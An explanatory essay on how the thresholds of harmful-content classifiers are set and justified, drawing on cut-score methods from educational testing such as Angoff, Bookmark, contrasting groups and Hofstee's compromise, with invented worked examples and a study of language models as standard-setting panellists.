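# Who sets the threshold on a harmful-content classifier, and how it can be justified

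## What a harm score is and what a threshold does to it

A harm classifier is a machine-learning model that scores a piece of content for how likely it is to break a rule about harmful content, or how severely it does so. Social media companies run these models on posts, news sites run them on reader comments, and AI companies run them on the requests people type into a chatbot and on the chatbot's answers. The score usually lies on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, but a post either stays up or comes down, and a request either goes through or fails. Somebody therefore has to pick a threshold, which is the score at or above which content is removed or blocked.

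Educational testing has an older version of the same problem. A licensing body has to turn a range of exam marks into passes and fails, and the mark that divides the two is called the cut score. Testing specialists have spent decades working out how to choose cut scores and arguing over whether any cut score can be valid.

### What goes in and what comes out

OpenAI's guide *Moderation* describes a free service for developers that takes text, images or both. The service returns a yes-or-no flag for the whole item, another for each of thirteen categories of harm, and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. The flag for violence is on and the flag for graphic violence is off, so OpenAI has already chosen a threshold for the flag. A developer who wants a different threshold can ignore the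 flag and apply their own to the score. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as automatic blocking decisions.

A classifier learns to score text from examples that people have labelled. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a training set that combines real data stripped of identifying details, labels from experts, and synthetic text. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) reports 38 million labelled training records for Perspective, a free service from the Google unit Jigsaw that scores comments for "toxicity". Training adjusts the model so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The written rule affects the scores only through the people who did the labelling. Conversation AI, the research group that built Perspective, explains a toxicity score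 as a measure of how similar a comment is to those that people have called toxic.

Perspective scores a short text without much of the context a human judge would want. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the score doesn't take into account the speaker, the target or the surrounding conversation. An insult between old friends therefore gets the same score as the same insult from a stranger. Perspective also reads only the first 501 characters. The service's last day is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It remains a useful case because Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, and its makers published far more about it than most companies do about their classifiers.

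### Three things a score can mean

A harassment score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance that the post breaks the harassment rule. On this reading, about eighty of every hundred posts that score 0.8 should turn out to be violations. OpenAI intends its scores to be read this way, and its *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) says they match the probability that content violates its policies more closely than before.

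Another reading is that eight people in ten would object to the post. Perspective's documentation tends to support this reading. According to *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), at least ten crowd workers rated each training comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", and the score represents how likely a reader is to perceive the comment as toxic. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains that a comment gets 0.6 if six out of ten raters called it toxic.

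These two readings can easily give different values for the same comment. Suppose a harassment rule exempts insults aimed at politicians. Eight in ten readers may object to a crude insult aimed at a politician, even though the chance that it breaks the rule is close to zero. In the survey behind *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives* (2021), 85% of comments drew some disagreement among raters. For most comments, then, some readers object and others don't, and somebody still has to decide what share of readers must object for a comment to count as a breach.

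It is disputed whether Perspective's score represents a share of raters. Hartmann and colleagues deny that it corresponds to annotator agreement or any other real-world quantity. They cite Jigsaw's own documentation, which says scores are normalised against a dataset that is half toxic and half not, a mix unlike any real comment section. They did not test their claim by counting raters' judgements, but the normalisation alone makes it unsafe to read a score as meaning that six in ten raters would agree.

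Finally, a harm score can be a grade of severity. Microsoft's *Harm categories* uses a scale from 0 to 7 for how serious the consequences of showing a text would be, and describes each level. Under hate, "I hate cats" is a 0 and an outright insult to a whole identity group is a 4. The grade doesn't measure how certain the classifier is or how many people would judge the text harmful. The levels are also only ranked, so a 6 is worse than a 3 but not necessarily twice as bad.

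Google reports both the probability that a response is harmful and the severity of the harm. In one sample output from Google's *Safety and content filters*, a blocked response scores 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content and 0.43 for its severity. *Safety settings*, Google's guide to a separate developer service, gives the example that "The robot punched me" may be more likely to count as unsafe, while "The robot slashed me up" describes something worse. Google's Cloud interface for developers blocks on either score by default, while the separate service blocks on probability alone. Under the same setting, "block medium and above", the Cloud interface therefore blocks a response with low probability and high severity, and the separate service lets it through.

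### Thresholds and the two errors

If *s* is the harm score and *t* the threshold, the system acts on the content whenever *s* ≥ *t*. A false positive is acceptable content that scores at or above *t*, and a false negative is harmful content that scores below it. Raising *t* can remove false positives but never add them, and can add false negatives but never remove them. Lowering *t* has the opposite effect, so with a fixed classifier, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by allowing more of the other.

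One classifier can have several thresholds. Unitary, which sells moderation software, suggests in *How to select thresholds* a high threshold for automatic blocking and a lower one for sending content to a human reviewer. For hate speech in video, it recommends 0.4448 for automated decisions and 0.0033 for anything a person should double-check, though these numbers mean little on their own. Large platforms work similarly. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes how some services take an item down at once when the classifier's confidence is high enough and queue less certain items for a moderator. Queued items may stay visible in the meantime, sometimes with reduced prominence.

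### An invented platform

Suppose a platform has 100,000 posts, of which 2,000 break its harassment rule. The prevalence of harassment, the share of all content that breaks the rule, is 2%. (Some companies count views instead of posts, as in Facebook's "prevalence" and YouTube's "violative view rate", which Ofcom cites.) A harm classifier scores every post, and the threshold determines which posts are flagged. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that are flagged.

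| Threshold | Violating posts flagged | Acceptable posts flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,800 | 4,900 | 26.9% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1,600 | 1,960 | 44.9% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 1,200 | 490 | 71.0% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 700 | 49 | 93.5% | 35% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches four in five violations and wrongly flags only 2% of the 98,000 acceptable posts. But more than half of the posts it flags are acceptable, because acceptable posts outnumber violations by 49 to 1. On a platform where 10% of posts are harassment, the same classifier with the same error rates would flag 8,000 violations and 1,800 acceptable posts, for a precision of 82%. Precision therefore depends on both the classifier and the platform, so a vendor's figure may not hold on a customer's site.

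If the platform uses two thresholds, it can remove posts that score 0.9 or higher and send those from 0.5 up to 0.9 to reviewers. It then removes 749 posts without human review, 49 of them wrongly. Reviewers receive 2,811 posts, about a third of which are violations. Another 400 violations score below 0.5 and stay up unless a user reports them.

Developers often publish a figure that doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, such as the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes performance across every possible threshold. A perfect score is 1. OpenAI's 2026 document reports 0.832 for harassment and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Developers can use these figures to compare classifiers, but not to decide where to set a classifier's threshold.

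The same posts, sorted into bands by score, show what the scores are worth as probabilities.

| Harm score | Posts in band | Violating posts | Share violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 93,300 | 200 | 0.2% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 3,140 | 200 | 6.4% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 1,870 | 400 | 21.4% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 941 | 500 | 53.1% |
| 0.9 and over | 749 | 700 | 93.5% |

A harm score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of violations, so that 70% of the content scored 0.7 breaks the rule. This classifier's scores are not calibrated, since 21.4% of the posts scored between 0.5 and 0.7 break the rule, when the share should be between 50% and 70%. The ranking is sound, because each band has a larger share of violations than the one below it, but the scores can't be read as probabilities. The first table shows 71% precision at a threshold of 0.7, which a hasty reader could mistake for calibration.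 The match is a coincidence, because the 71% includes posts that score above 0.9, and about half of the posts between 0.7 and 0.9 break the rule.

Scores can end up too high when a developer tunes them on a dataset with far more violations than the platform has. Suppose a score of 0.6 is correct on a dataset where half the items are violations, so that an item with that score has 3 to 2 odds of being one. At 2% prevalence, those odds shrink by a factor of 49, and the chance of a violation drops to about 3%. Scores may also differ from category to category. Unitary warns that its scores are uncalibrated, so that 0.7 for one hate symbol does not mean the same as 0.7 for another, and tells customers to set a threshold for each. A platform can still use a threshold, but "we remove at 0.7" is uninformative until somebody has counted how many of the items scoring above 0.7 are violations.

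### The standard in words and the number

The measurement theorist Michael Kane, writing about lawyers' licensing exams in The Bar Examiner (2002), distinguished the performance standard from the passing score, which people tend to confuse. The performance standard describes in words the competence a candidate needs. The passing score, his term for the cut score, is the point on the scale that puts that description into effect. He compared them to two sides of a coin, since the description also explains what the score is supposed to mean.

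Both the description of the required competence and the number chosen to represent it can be vague. Everyone may agree that a lifeguard must be able to swim out and bring back an unconscious person, but disagree about the distance, the speed and the person's weight. Here the description is agreed and the number is uncertain. For a lawyer, the description itself is unclear, since competence comes in degrees and in many varieties, and nothing obvious marks the point where it becomes sufficient. Kane thought this the more serious problem. Some imprecision in the number is tolerable if the description is clear, but without a clear description there is no basis for choosing even a rough number.

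For a harm classifier, the performance standard is the description of what should fall on each side of the line, and published descriptions often give little detail. OpenAI defines harassment as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target", which doesn't explain what makes language harassing or how much of it is too much. Microsoft's severity levels are more useful because a customer who blocks at level 4 can look up what that level covers. Some of the descriptions are still odd. Level 2 under hate covers positive characterisation of identity groups, and the example text is "I hate you."

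Any threshold, however well described, produces borderline cases that fall just to one side of it. Kane conceded that exam candidates one point either side of a passing score hardly differ. The same is true of posts that score 0.69 and 0.71 when the threshold is 0.7.

### Where the line can move

A platform can change what it removes by rewriting the rule. Ofcom treats this as setting policy rather than enforcing it, and describes a choice between broad prohibitions that catch harmless content and narrow ones that let harm through. Suppose the invented platform exempts insults aimed at politicians, which make up 300 of its 2,000 violations. Prevalence falls to 1.7%. But the classifier still gives those 300 posts the same scores, and every one it flags is now a false positive until someone relabels the data or adjusts the model.

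Labels and training can also shift the line while the published rule stays the same. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity required a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to drive people out of a discussion. Its instructions to raters, as Hartmann and colleagues note, accepted either one, so the model learned a wider category than the one Jigsaw announced. Jigsaw later retrained the model without offering numbered versions that users could keep using. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), which Hartmann and colleagues cite, rescored a standard collection of prompts, unchanged, with a newer version. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number that counted as toxic.

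Developers who build on someone else's classifier also face this risk. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service and warns that rules based on its scores may need recalibration, even though its 2024 announcement promised much more consistent scores across future models. Google's Cloud filters are steadier because Google does not update the configurable filter for a model it has already released.

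Finally, Kane observed that the effect of changing a threshold is entirely predictable once the distribution of scores is known. In June 1998, for example, the US National Institutes of Health lowered the body mass index at which an adult counts as overweight, from 28 to 25 for someone five feet six inches tall, which reclassified 29 million Americans as overweight. On the invented platform, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 catches 400 more violations and flags 1,470 more acceptable posts. Whether that is a good trade is a matter of judgment. Testing bodies have formal procedures for making such judgments, and a platform can reduce them to arithmetic if it is willing to assign a number to how bad each kind of error is.

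## How testing bodies set a passing score

A testing body sets its passing score, or cut score, through a documented procedure called standard setting. A panel of qualified people makes many small judgments, and a statistician combines them into a number. Early specialists wrote as though a correct cut score already existed and a good enough study would find it. That idea had been losing support since the late 1970s, when Gene Glass attacked cut scores as arbitrary, and Cizek drops it in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores*. He defines standard setting, by analogy with due process in law, as following "a prescribed, rational system of rules or procedures" that ends in a number.

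Many people's livelihoods depend on passing scores. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, cite estimates that more than 1,100 professions in the United States require a licence and that about 30% of workers hold one. State agencies grant licences, while bodies run by the professions usually grant certificates for more advanced practice, such as a medical specialty. Both are meant to protect the public from incompetent practitioners. School systems use the same score-setting procedures to sort pupils into levels such as basic, proficient and advanced.

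Before any panel meets, officials should state which decisions the cut score will serve and what will happen to the people who fail, according to Zieky and Perie's *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, a guide from the test maker ETS. They point out that if passing someone who deserves to fail does no harm, the best policy is to pass everyone and skip the cut score.

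### Choosing and training the panel

Zieky and Perie recommend 10 to 15 panellists, who will probably need at least two full days to set the cut scores for one test. A state that wants cut scores for reading and mathematics in six grades has to hold twelve of these meetings. With 13 panellists at each two-day meeting, that takes 312 days of panellists' time and another 96 days of staff time.

Licensing and certification panels usually consist of practitioners. Babcock's *Standard Setting Produces Fair Results on Initial Certification Exams* describes the American Board of Radiology's panel as volunteers whom the board has already certified. For school tests, the panellists are mostly teachers who know the subject and the age group. Panels for a high school graduation test may also include people from universities and from industries that hire the graduates. Specialists disagree about who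 should serve. Cizek reports that the measurement specialist Richard Jaeger wanted to draw on every population with a legitimate interest in the outcome, while others wanted only subject experts. As a compromise, Cizek proposes inviting people who have a stake in the result and also know the field and the examinees. Practitioners can have a conflict of interest, since a high cut score keeps competitors out. Margolis and colleagues note that critics of licensing have long compared it to the medieval guilds for this reason.

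A larger panel normally gives a more stable average. But the usual formula for that stability assumes that panellists are a random sample of everyone who could have served, and testing bodies rarely recruit that way. Cizek advises using as many panellists as the budget allows.

Training covers what the panellists will do, why, and how the organisers will combine their judgments. They practise on sample questions and then fill in a form that shows whether they have understood the task. Often they also sit the test themselves. Zieky and Perie recommend this partly because panellists who can see the right answers tend to underestimate how hard the questions are, which pushes the cut score up, while panellists without the answer key may feel that they are the ones being examined. Sitting the test first and getting the key afterwards deals with both problems.

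### Agreeing on the borderline examinee

Panellists start from the written performance standard. Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards*, recommend that a separate committee write it beforehand and that the policymaking body approve it. The level of detail is hard to get right. A vague description gives panellists no guidance, but a long list of skills will be false of many of the people it is meant to describe, because examinees can reach the same total score by answering different questions correctly.

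The panel then has to picture a borderline examinee, who only just deserves to pass, rather than a typical competent one. This is because the cut score has to separate the weakest person who should pass from the strongest who should fail. Leo Nedelsky, who published one of the first formal methods in 1954, called the borderline examinee the "F-D student", after the grades on either side of the line. *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams*, a study of practice papers for the Korean nursing licence, describes one way to define this person. For each subject, the panellists listed the nursing tasks a new graduate can and can't do, debated the lists in small groups and then together, and used the results to write a description of the borderline examinee.

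Some panels get less guidance. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026) told their panel to imagine a student of average diligence who knows enough for a borderline pass but struggles to score above the cut-off. This is close to circular, because the panel's job was to set that cut-off.

Burr, Zahra and colleagues (2017) argue in *Angoff anchor statements* that panellists should judge the minimum acceptable performance by every candidate, rather than the likely performance of a borderline examinee. Panellists would base this judgement on how important each item is, not on how hard some subgroup would find it. The proposal is appealing for licensing because patients need their doctor to know the maximum dose, even if borderline doctors tend to get that question wrong. The drawback is that a statement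 about what everyone ought to know can't be compared with how real examinees did, whereas a forecast about borderline examinees can.

### First ratings with Angoff's method

The most common method in the health professions is named after William Angoff, who described it in 1971 and credited it to his colleague Ledyard Tucker. For each test item, panellists estimate the probability that a borderline examinee would answer correctly. Panellists who prefer not to think in probabilities can imagine 100 borderline examinees and estimate how many would get the item right. On a multiple-choice item, the estimate shouldn't normally fall below the chance of guessing correctly.

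Each probability is also the borderline examinee's expected score on that item, so adding up a panellist's estimates gives the expected score on the whole test. The cut score is the average of the panellists' totals. Here is an invented example with three panellists and five items.

| Item | Panellist A | Panellist B | Panellist C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
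| 3 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Total | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

The three totals add up to 9.6, so the cut score is their average, 3.2 out of 5. Nobody can score 3.2 on five right-or-wrong items. Cizek advises rounding up, so an examinee needs 4. On this short test, rounding up raises the requirement from 64% to 80%, but on a 100-item test it would add less than one percentage point.

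The organisers can also use the median of the totals, or drop the highest and lowest before averaging, so that one very strict panellist doesn't move the result much. Zieky and Perie say that organisers should tell panellists about any such trimming before the calculation, or the strictest and most lenient may suspect that somebody is discriminating against them. They also point out that if the cut score equals the borderline examinee's expected score, about half of borderline examinees will fail, even when every estimate is right.

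### Discussion, feedback and later rounds

After making their first estimates, the panellists show each other their numbers. In the procedure Zieky and Perie recommend, the group moves on if the estimates are within about 10 percentage points of each other. Otherwise someone with a high estimate and someone with a low one each explain their reasoning, and everybody may revise, but they don't have to agree. In the example above, only item 4 needs discussion. Panellist A may have noticed a tempting wrong answer that the other two overlooked, or C may know that every course covers the topic.

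Panellists need this help because they are not very good at the task. *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* describes how panellists can have quite different ideas of the borderline candidate, how specialists may not know what a generalist at that stage has learned, and how novices' estimates tend to revert to the mean. In a study by Kassab and colleagues, ten faculty members at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates each rated 120 items after two hours of training, without discussing them. Their individual cut scores ran from 59% to 81%. The students' average mark was 74.6%, so a student with that mark would have failed under the strictest panellist's cut score, while the most lenient panellist's was a full standard deviation below the average.

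The panel's average estimates correlated at 0.44 with the share of students who answered each item correctly, so they accounted for about a fifth of the variation in difficulty. We shouldn't expect a perfect correlation, because the shares came from the whole class and the estimates concerned only borderline students. Still, about 65% of the variation in the estimates came from individual panellists' reactions to particular items, combined with noise, and only 18% came from differences between items that the panel as a whole agreed on.

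Errors on single items affect the cut score less than these figures suggest, because a panellist's overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel out over 120 items. A panellist's general strictness or leniency doesn't cancel out, and only adding panellists can reduce its effect. Kassab and colleagues put the standard error of the ten-person cut score at 2.3 percentage points, and their figures imply that nearly all of it came from differences in strictness. If the whole panel overestimates borderline examinees, statistics that measure agreement between panellists won't reveal it.

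To correct an error the panellists share, the organisers show them how many examinees answered each item correctly. Suppose 45% of all examinees got item 4 right. Panellist C, who gave the borderline examinee a 65% chance, has assumed that a borderline examinee does better than the average one, and will probably lower the estimate. If C lowers it to 40%, the cut score falls from 3.2 to about 3.1. Zieky and Perie warn that panellists need to be told plainly that the average examinee is rarely the borderline one. A panel that copied the observed percentages would set the cut score at the average mark and fail about half the examinees.

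The panel may also see how many people would have failed at its provisional cut score. Panels commonly make a first round of judgments without data, discuss the results alongside data on real examinees, and then judge again. Some specialists object that hearing how many would fail biases panellists' judgments about what people should know. Zieky and Perie answer that every judgment about what people should do rests on a belief about what they can do, and they would rather panellists' beliefs were accurate. Nobody, they point out, would require pupils to run a mile in three minutes. I accept this as a defence of showing data, but it doesn't settle how much weight the data should get. Even specialists who favour feedback disagree about what to show and when.

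### The recommendation and the board's decision

The panel's final number is only a recommendation. Cizek and colleagues stress that panels rarely set standards themselves. A body with legal or institutional authority, such as a state board of education, a medical board or a licensing agency, can adopt, change or reject the number.

Boards may change a panel's cut score because they prefer to pass candidates in doubtful cases, want to smooth out odd jumps in pass rates between school grades, or want to allow for random error in test scores. Kassab and colleagues made the last kind of adjustment by subtracting one standard error of measurement, the typical gap between a student's mark and the average that student would get over many equivalent tests. With a standard deviation of 15 points and a reliability of 0.91, the standard error was 15 × √(1 − 0.91), or 4.5 points, and the cut score dropped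 from 69.1% to 64.7%. This drop was almost twice the standard error of the panel's judgments.

For licensing exams, the 1999 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which Cizek and colleagues quote, says that the passing level should depend on the knowledge and skills the occupation requires, and that nobody should adjust it to control how many people pass. Yet boards and panels routinely look at predicted failure rates. They can legitimately treat a startling rate as a sign that the panel misjudged the items, but it is not legitimate to work backwards from the number of new licence holders they would like, even though both approaches could produce the same cut score.

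Zieky and Perie want the written record of the study to include the panellists' qualifications, their ratings at every round, the data they saw and the policymakers' reasons for any adjustment. They want enough detail for someone to defend the study long after the participants have forgotten it. After the cut score has been used for a round of testing, the officials should check whether the failure rate is far from what they expected and whether the results fit what teachers know about the pupils.

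### Bookmark and other methods that judge test items

Angoff's method is one of several in which panellists judge test items without looking at any examinees. Nedelsky's older method, another of these, works only for multiple choice. Panellists cross out the answers that a borderline examinee would recognise as wrong, and the method assumes the examinee guesses among the rest, so an item with three answers left counts as 1/3. An item can't get a value between 1/2 and 1, and panellists hesitate to give a 1 because it means every borderline examinee would get the item right. This may be why the method often gives lower cut scores than others.

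In Robert Ebel's 1972 method, panellists sort the items into twelve groups by difficulty and importance. They then estimate what percentage of each group a borderline examinee would answer correctly, rather than making a separate estimate for every item. In Cizek's example, five panellists sort 100 items and arrive at a cut score of 75.26%, or 76 items correct.

Lewis, Mitzel and Green introduced the Bookmark method in the mid-1990s, and it became very popular for state school tests. Panellists get a booklet of the test items, ordered from easiest to hardest based on real examinees' answers. Each panellist reads from the front, asks whether a borderline examinee would be likely to get each item right, and places a bookmark at the first "no". An essay question worth three points appears three times, once for each point, because the third point is harder to earn than the first. Panellists discuss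 their bookmarks, see data on the items and on the effects of different placements, and usually get further rounds to revise their placements. The group's cut score is typically the median of the panellists' cut scores.

"Likely" has to be defined by a number, known as the response probability. The method's developers chose 0.67, so an examinee counts as likely to answer an item correctly if the chance is at least about two thirds. The choice affects the result because a statistician uses it to convert each bookmark into a level of ability. The conversion relies on item response theory, a family of models that place examinees and items on one scale. In the simplest model, an examinee of ability *θ* answers an item of difficulty *b* correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*)). The chance is one half when *θ* = *b* and two thirds when *θ* = *b* + ln 2, which is about 0.69 higher.

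Suppose the bookmark points to an item with a difficulty of 0.5. With a response probability of one half, the cut is at an ability of 0.5, and an examinee at that level has a 62% chance of answering an item of difficulty 0 correctly. With a response probability of two thirds, the cut is at 1.19 and the chance on the same item is 77%, so the same bookmark sets a noticeably stricter standard. In principle, panellists would cancel out the difference by placing their bookmarks later in the booklet when "likely" means one half. But they would have to tell a 50% chance from a 67% chance for an imagined examinee.

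### Methods that judge people or their work

In the other family of methods, panellists judge real people, or real samples of their work, instead of an imaginary examinee, and the organisers compare those judgments with test scores. Zieky and Perie prefer these methods where possible, since teachers and supervisors judge other people's skills all the time but almost nobody estimates item probabilities. Employers may have a fair claim to a say in a graduation test, but most of them have never watched many pupils do mathematics, so they can serve on an Angoff panel but not on this kind.

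The borderline group method is the simplest. Panellists need only name the examinees they consider borderline, and the cut score is the median of those examinees' test scores. These scores should be close together if the method is working. If they are spread across the scale, panellists may have used "borderline" for people they didn't know well enough to judge, or may have been thinking of something the test doesn't measure, such as punctuality.

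Few candidates are truly borderline, so a variant called borderline regression uses everyone's results. *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training* describes its use in South Africa, in exams where trainee doctors move between practical stations. Examiners complete a detailed checklist for each candidate and also give an overall rating, such as clearly a family physician, borderline, or clearly not. A regression line fitted to all the candidates' results then gives the checklist score that corresponds to a borderline rating. The method needs a large number of candidates to be reliable, which smaller postgraduate exams don't have.

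In the contrasting groups method, panellists sort examinees into qualified and unqualified without seeing their scores. The organisers then calculate the share judged qualified at each score level, and usually set the cut score where that share reaches 50%. Suppose panellists judge ten examinees in each five-point band from 51–55 to 71–75, and find 2, 4, 3, 6 and 8 of them qualified. The dip in the third band is probably due to the small numbers, so the organisers smooth the figures by averaging each band with its two neighbours. This gives 30%, 43% and 57% for the three middle bands. The share reaches 50% between 65 and 66, so the cut score is 66. Different smoothing methods can give slightly different cut scores, and Zieky and Perie recommend choosing the method before collecting any data, so that nobody can accuse the organisers of picking the one that gave the result they wanted.

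The 50% rule treats passing an unqualified person and failing a qualified one as equally bad. If the first error is twice as bad as the second, the cut score moves up to the point where 67% of examinees are qualified. Contrasting groups is the only method in Zieky and Perie's guide that lets a testing body estimate how often each error will occur, and they think it has the strongest theoretical rationale. A reasonable target is at least 100 judged examinees in each category, which can mean judging many more overall if few people fail.

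Some researchers skip the judging and compare groups that already exist. *Establishing a minimum passing score for the rating scale in simulation training*, which covers a procedure for treating newborn babies' lungs, fitted one curve to novices' scores and another to experienced staff's scores, and set the passing score where the curves crossed. This method is quick, but it assumes that the experienced staff are competent and the novices aren't.

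The Body of Work method, a relative of contrasting groups, suits essays and other written work. Panellists read everything a student wrote on the test and assign the whole set of answers to a level. They practise on five to eight sets and then sort about 30 that cover the full range of scores, again without seeing the scores. In Zieky and Perie's illustration, all the panellists place sets below 46 points in the basic level and those from 61 to 71 in the proficient level, but they disagree about sets from 46 to 60, so the cut score between the two levels must lie in that range. In a last round, the panellists sort 20 to 30 more sets from that range to find the score that best separates the levels.

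### Hofstee's compromise

All these methods can produce a cut score that nobody would accept. In the early 1980s the Dutch psychologist Willem Hofstee proposed asking panellists directly what they would accept. Each panellist gives the lowest and highest cut scores they would tolerate, whatever the results, and the lowest and highest failure rates they would tolerate.

Suppose the panel's average limits are 55% and 70% for the cut score, and 5% and 25% for the failure rate. On a graph with the cut score along the bottom and the failure rate up the side, the organisers draw a straight line from the most lenient cut score with the highest failure rate (55, 25) to the strictest cut score with the lowest failure rate (70, 5). They then draw a curve showing what share of examinees would fail at each possible cut score. The cut score is set where the curve crosses the line. If 17% of examinees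 scored below 61%, the two cross there and the cut score is 61%. If the group is very weak or very strong, the curve may not cross the line, and the panel has to reconsider its limits. Some medical schools keep the method in reserve for when an Angoff result seems unrealistic.

Other methods set the cut score entirely by how examinees did, without an absolute standard. Kassab and colleagues tried one devised by Cohen-Schotanus and van der Vleuten. Its cut score is the mark a student would get by guessing, plus 60% of the gap between that mark and the 95th-percentile student's mark. This gave a cut score of 68.2% and failed 35.6% of the class, against 28.8% for the Angoff panel. However, the comparison looks unsound. On a test with four options per item, the formula can't give more than 70%, so 68.2% can't already include the 4.5-point reduction that Kassab and colleagues say they applied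 to every cut score. With the reduction, it would be 63.7%, slightly more lenient than the Angoff result.

### Language models as panellists

Experts' time is expensive, and the Angoff task consists of reading questions and writing down numbers, so researchers have begun to try language models on it. The work from 2025 mostly concerned the related problem of predicting how hard an item is. In *Review of Text-Based Approaches to Item Difficulty Modeling in Large-Scale Assessments*, Peters, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 37 articles on predicting difficulty from an item's text and found moderate to high accuracy. A standard-setting panel has to predict difficulty for borderline examinees in particular, which is harder to check.

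Kassab and colleagues describe their 2026 study as the first published comparison of language models with human panellists in Angoff standard setting for medical education. They gave five models (versions of GPT, Grok, DeepSeek, Claude and Google's medical model MedGemma) the 120 items that the ten faculty members had rated, along with the answers and the same training slides and list of students' past grade averages. They asked each model to act as a faculty expert and estimate what percentage of minimally competent students would get each item right.

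| | Ten faculty members | Five language models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cut score | 69.1% | 68.9% |
| Range of individual cut scores | 59.2% to 81.2% | 66.2% to 72.2% |
| Standard error of the panel's cut score | 2.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Correlation with observed item difficulty | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The two panels' means are very close, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −2.2 to 2.9 points. Kassab and colleagues also report that both panels passed the same 52 students and failed the same 21. This adds no evidence beyond the closeness of the means, because the cut scores after adjustment for measurement error were 64.67% and 64.48%, which both require 78 correct answers on a 120-item test.

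The models' narrower spread is harder to interpret. They may agree because they were trained on much the same text, in which case their five judgments amount to fewer than five independent opinions. Kassab and colleagues ran each model only once, so it is unknown whether a model would give the same cut score if run again. Both panels had also seen the same grade averages, which could have pulled them towards the same answer. The researchers acknowledge these limitations, and they did not test whether the models' higher correlation with item difficulty could be due to chance.

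When the researchers asked the models to explain their estimates, the answers differed a good deal. DeepSeek had picked out students whose grade averages were near the pass mark. Grok described someone who makes common and predictable errors. MedGemma described no student and had simply lowered its estimates as the items got harder. A human panel spends its first hours agreeing on who the borderline examinee is, but these models arrived at nearly the same cut score without such agreement. Either the picture of the borderline examinee matters less than the guides imply, or the shared grade averages largely determined the cut score. Repeating the study without the grades would help show which. For now, Kassab and colleagues recommend using models to help human panels, not to replace them in high-stakes exams.

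## Setting a harm threshold with a panel of judges

Nobody appears to have published a full standard-setting study for a harm classifier in use, with a written performance standard, a trained panel and a record of how the panel's judgments became the threshold. But most standard-setting methods from educational testing would carry over, with the exception of Angoff's. Bookmark, contrasting groups, Body of Work and Hofstee's compromise all have direct counterparts, and a platform could run any of them with a dozen people and a sample of its own posts.

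### Why Angoff's method fits badly

An Angoff cut score is a sum of estimates for separate test items. A post has no such items, because the classifier gives the whole post one score. If panellists instead estimated how many of 100 people would say that a borderline post breaks the rule, their answer would always be about 50, since that is roughly what makes a post borderline. This would not help them choose which harm score to use as the threshold.

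The Angoff method could work if the harm score were a total of separate ratings. *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) describes such a scale for hate speech. About 10,000 paid raters answered ten questions about each comment they saw, such as whether it was insulting, dehumanised a group or called for violence. The answers were worth up to 32 points in total, and a statistical model turned the points into a position on a scale from about −8 to +5. The researchers then trained a language model to predict that position from the text. A panel could imagine a comment that only just counts as hate speech, estimate its points on each question and add them up.

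Adding up scores lets a high score on one part offset a low score on another, a drawback that Zieky and Perie discuss for school tests. Suppose the cut scores are 30 for algebra and 26 for geometry. A student who scores 36 in algebra and 20 in geometry passes if only the total counts, but fails if each part counts separately. Zieky and Perie think totals make sense in many academic subjects, but not in a language test, where good reading shouldn't make up for being unable to speak. Hate speech looks more like the language test, because a politely worded call to kill the members of a group earns few points for insult and could end up with a lower total than a string of crude abuse.

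### Bookmark

For a Bookmark study, the organisers print a sample of posts in order of harm score, lowest first. Each panellist reads the posts in that order and marks where they begin to break the rule. The organisers can skip the statistical conversion that a test needs, because the marked post already has a harm score.

Suppose twelve panellists do this for the invented platform's harassment rule and place their bookmarks at 0.50, 0.52, 0.58, 0.60, 0.62, 0.65, 0.66, 0.70, 0.72, 0.74, 0.78 and 0.85. The mean is 0.66, though a different twelve people would probably produce a different mean. If posts are spread evenly within each score band, a threshold of 0.66 flags about 2,060 posts, and 62% of them break the rule.

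The word "begin" is too vague. On this platform, about one post in 470 breaks the rule among those scoring under 0.3, one in five between 0.5 and 0.7, and about half between 0.7 and 0.9. Panellists who stop at the first violation will stop at a point that depends on which posts happened to be sampled. Those who wait until nearly every post is a violation will read past 0.9. The organisers therefore have to give a more exact instruction, such as to place the bookmark where at least five of the next ten posts break the rule. The original method uses the response probability for this purpose.

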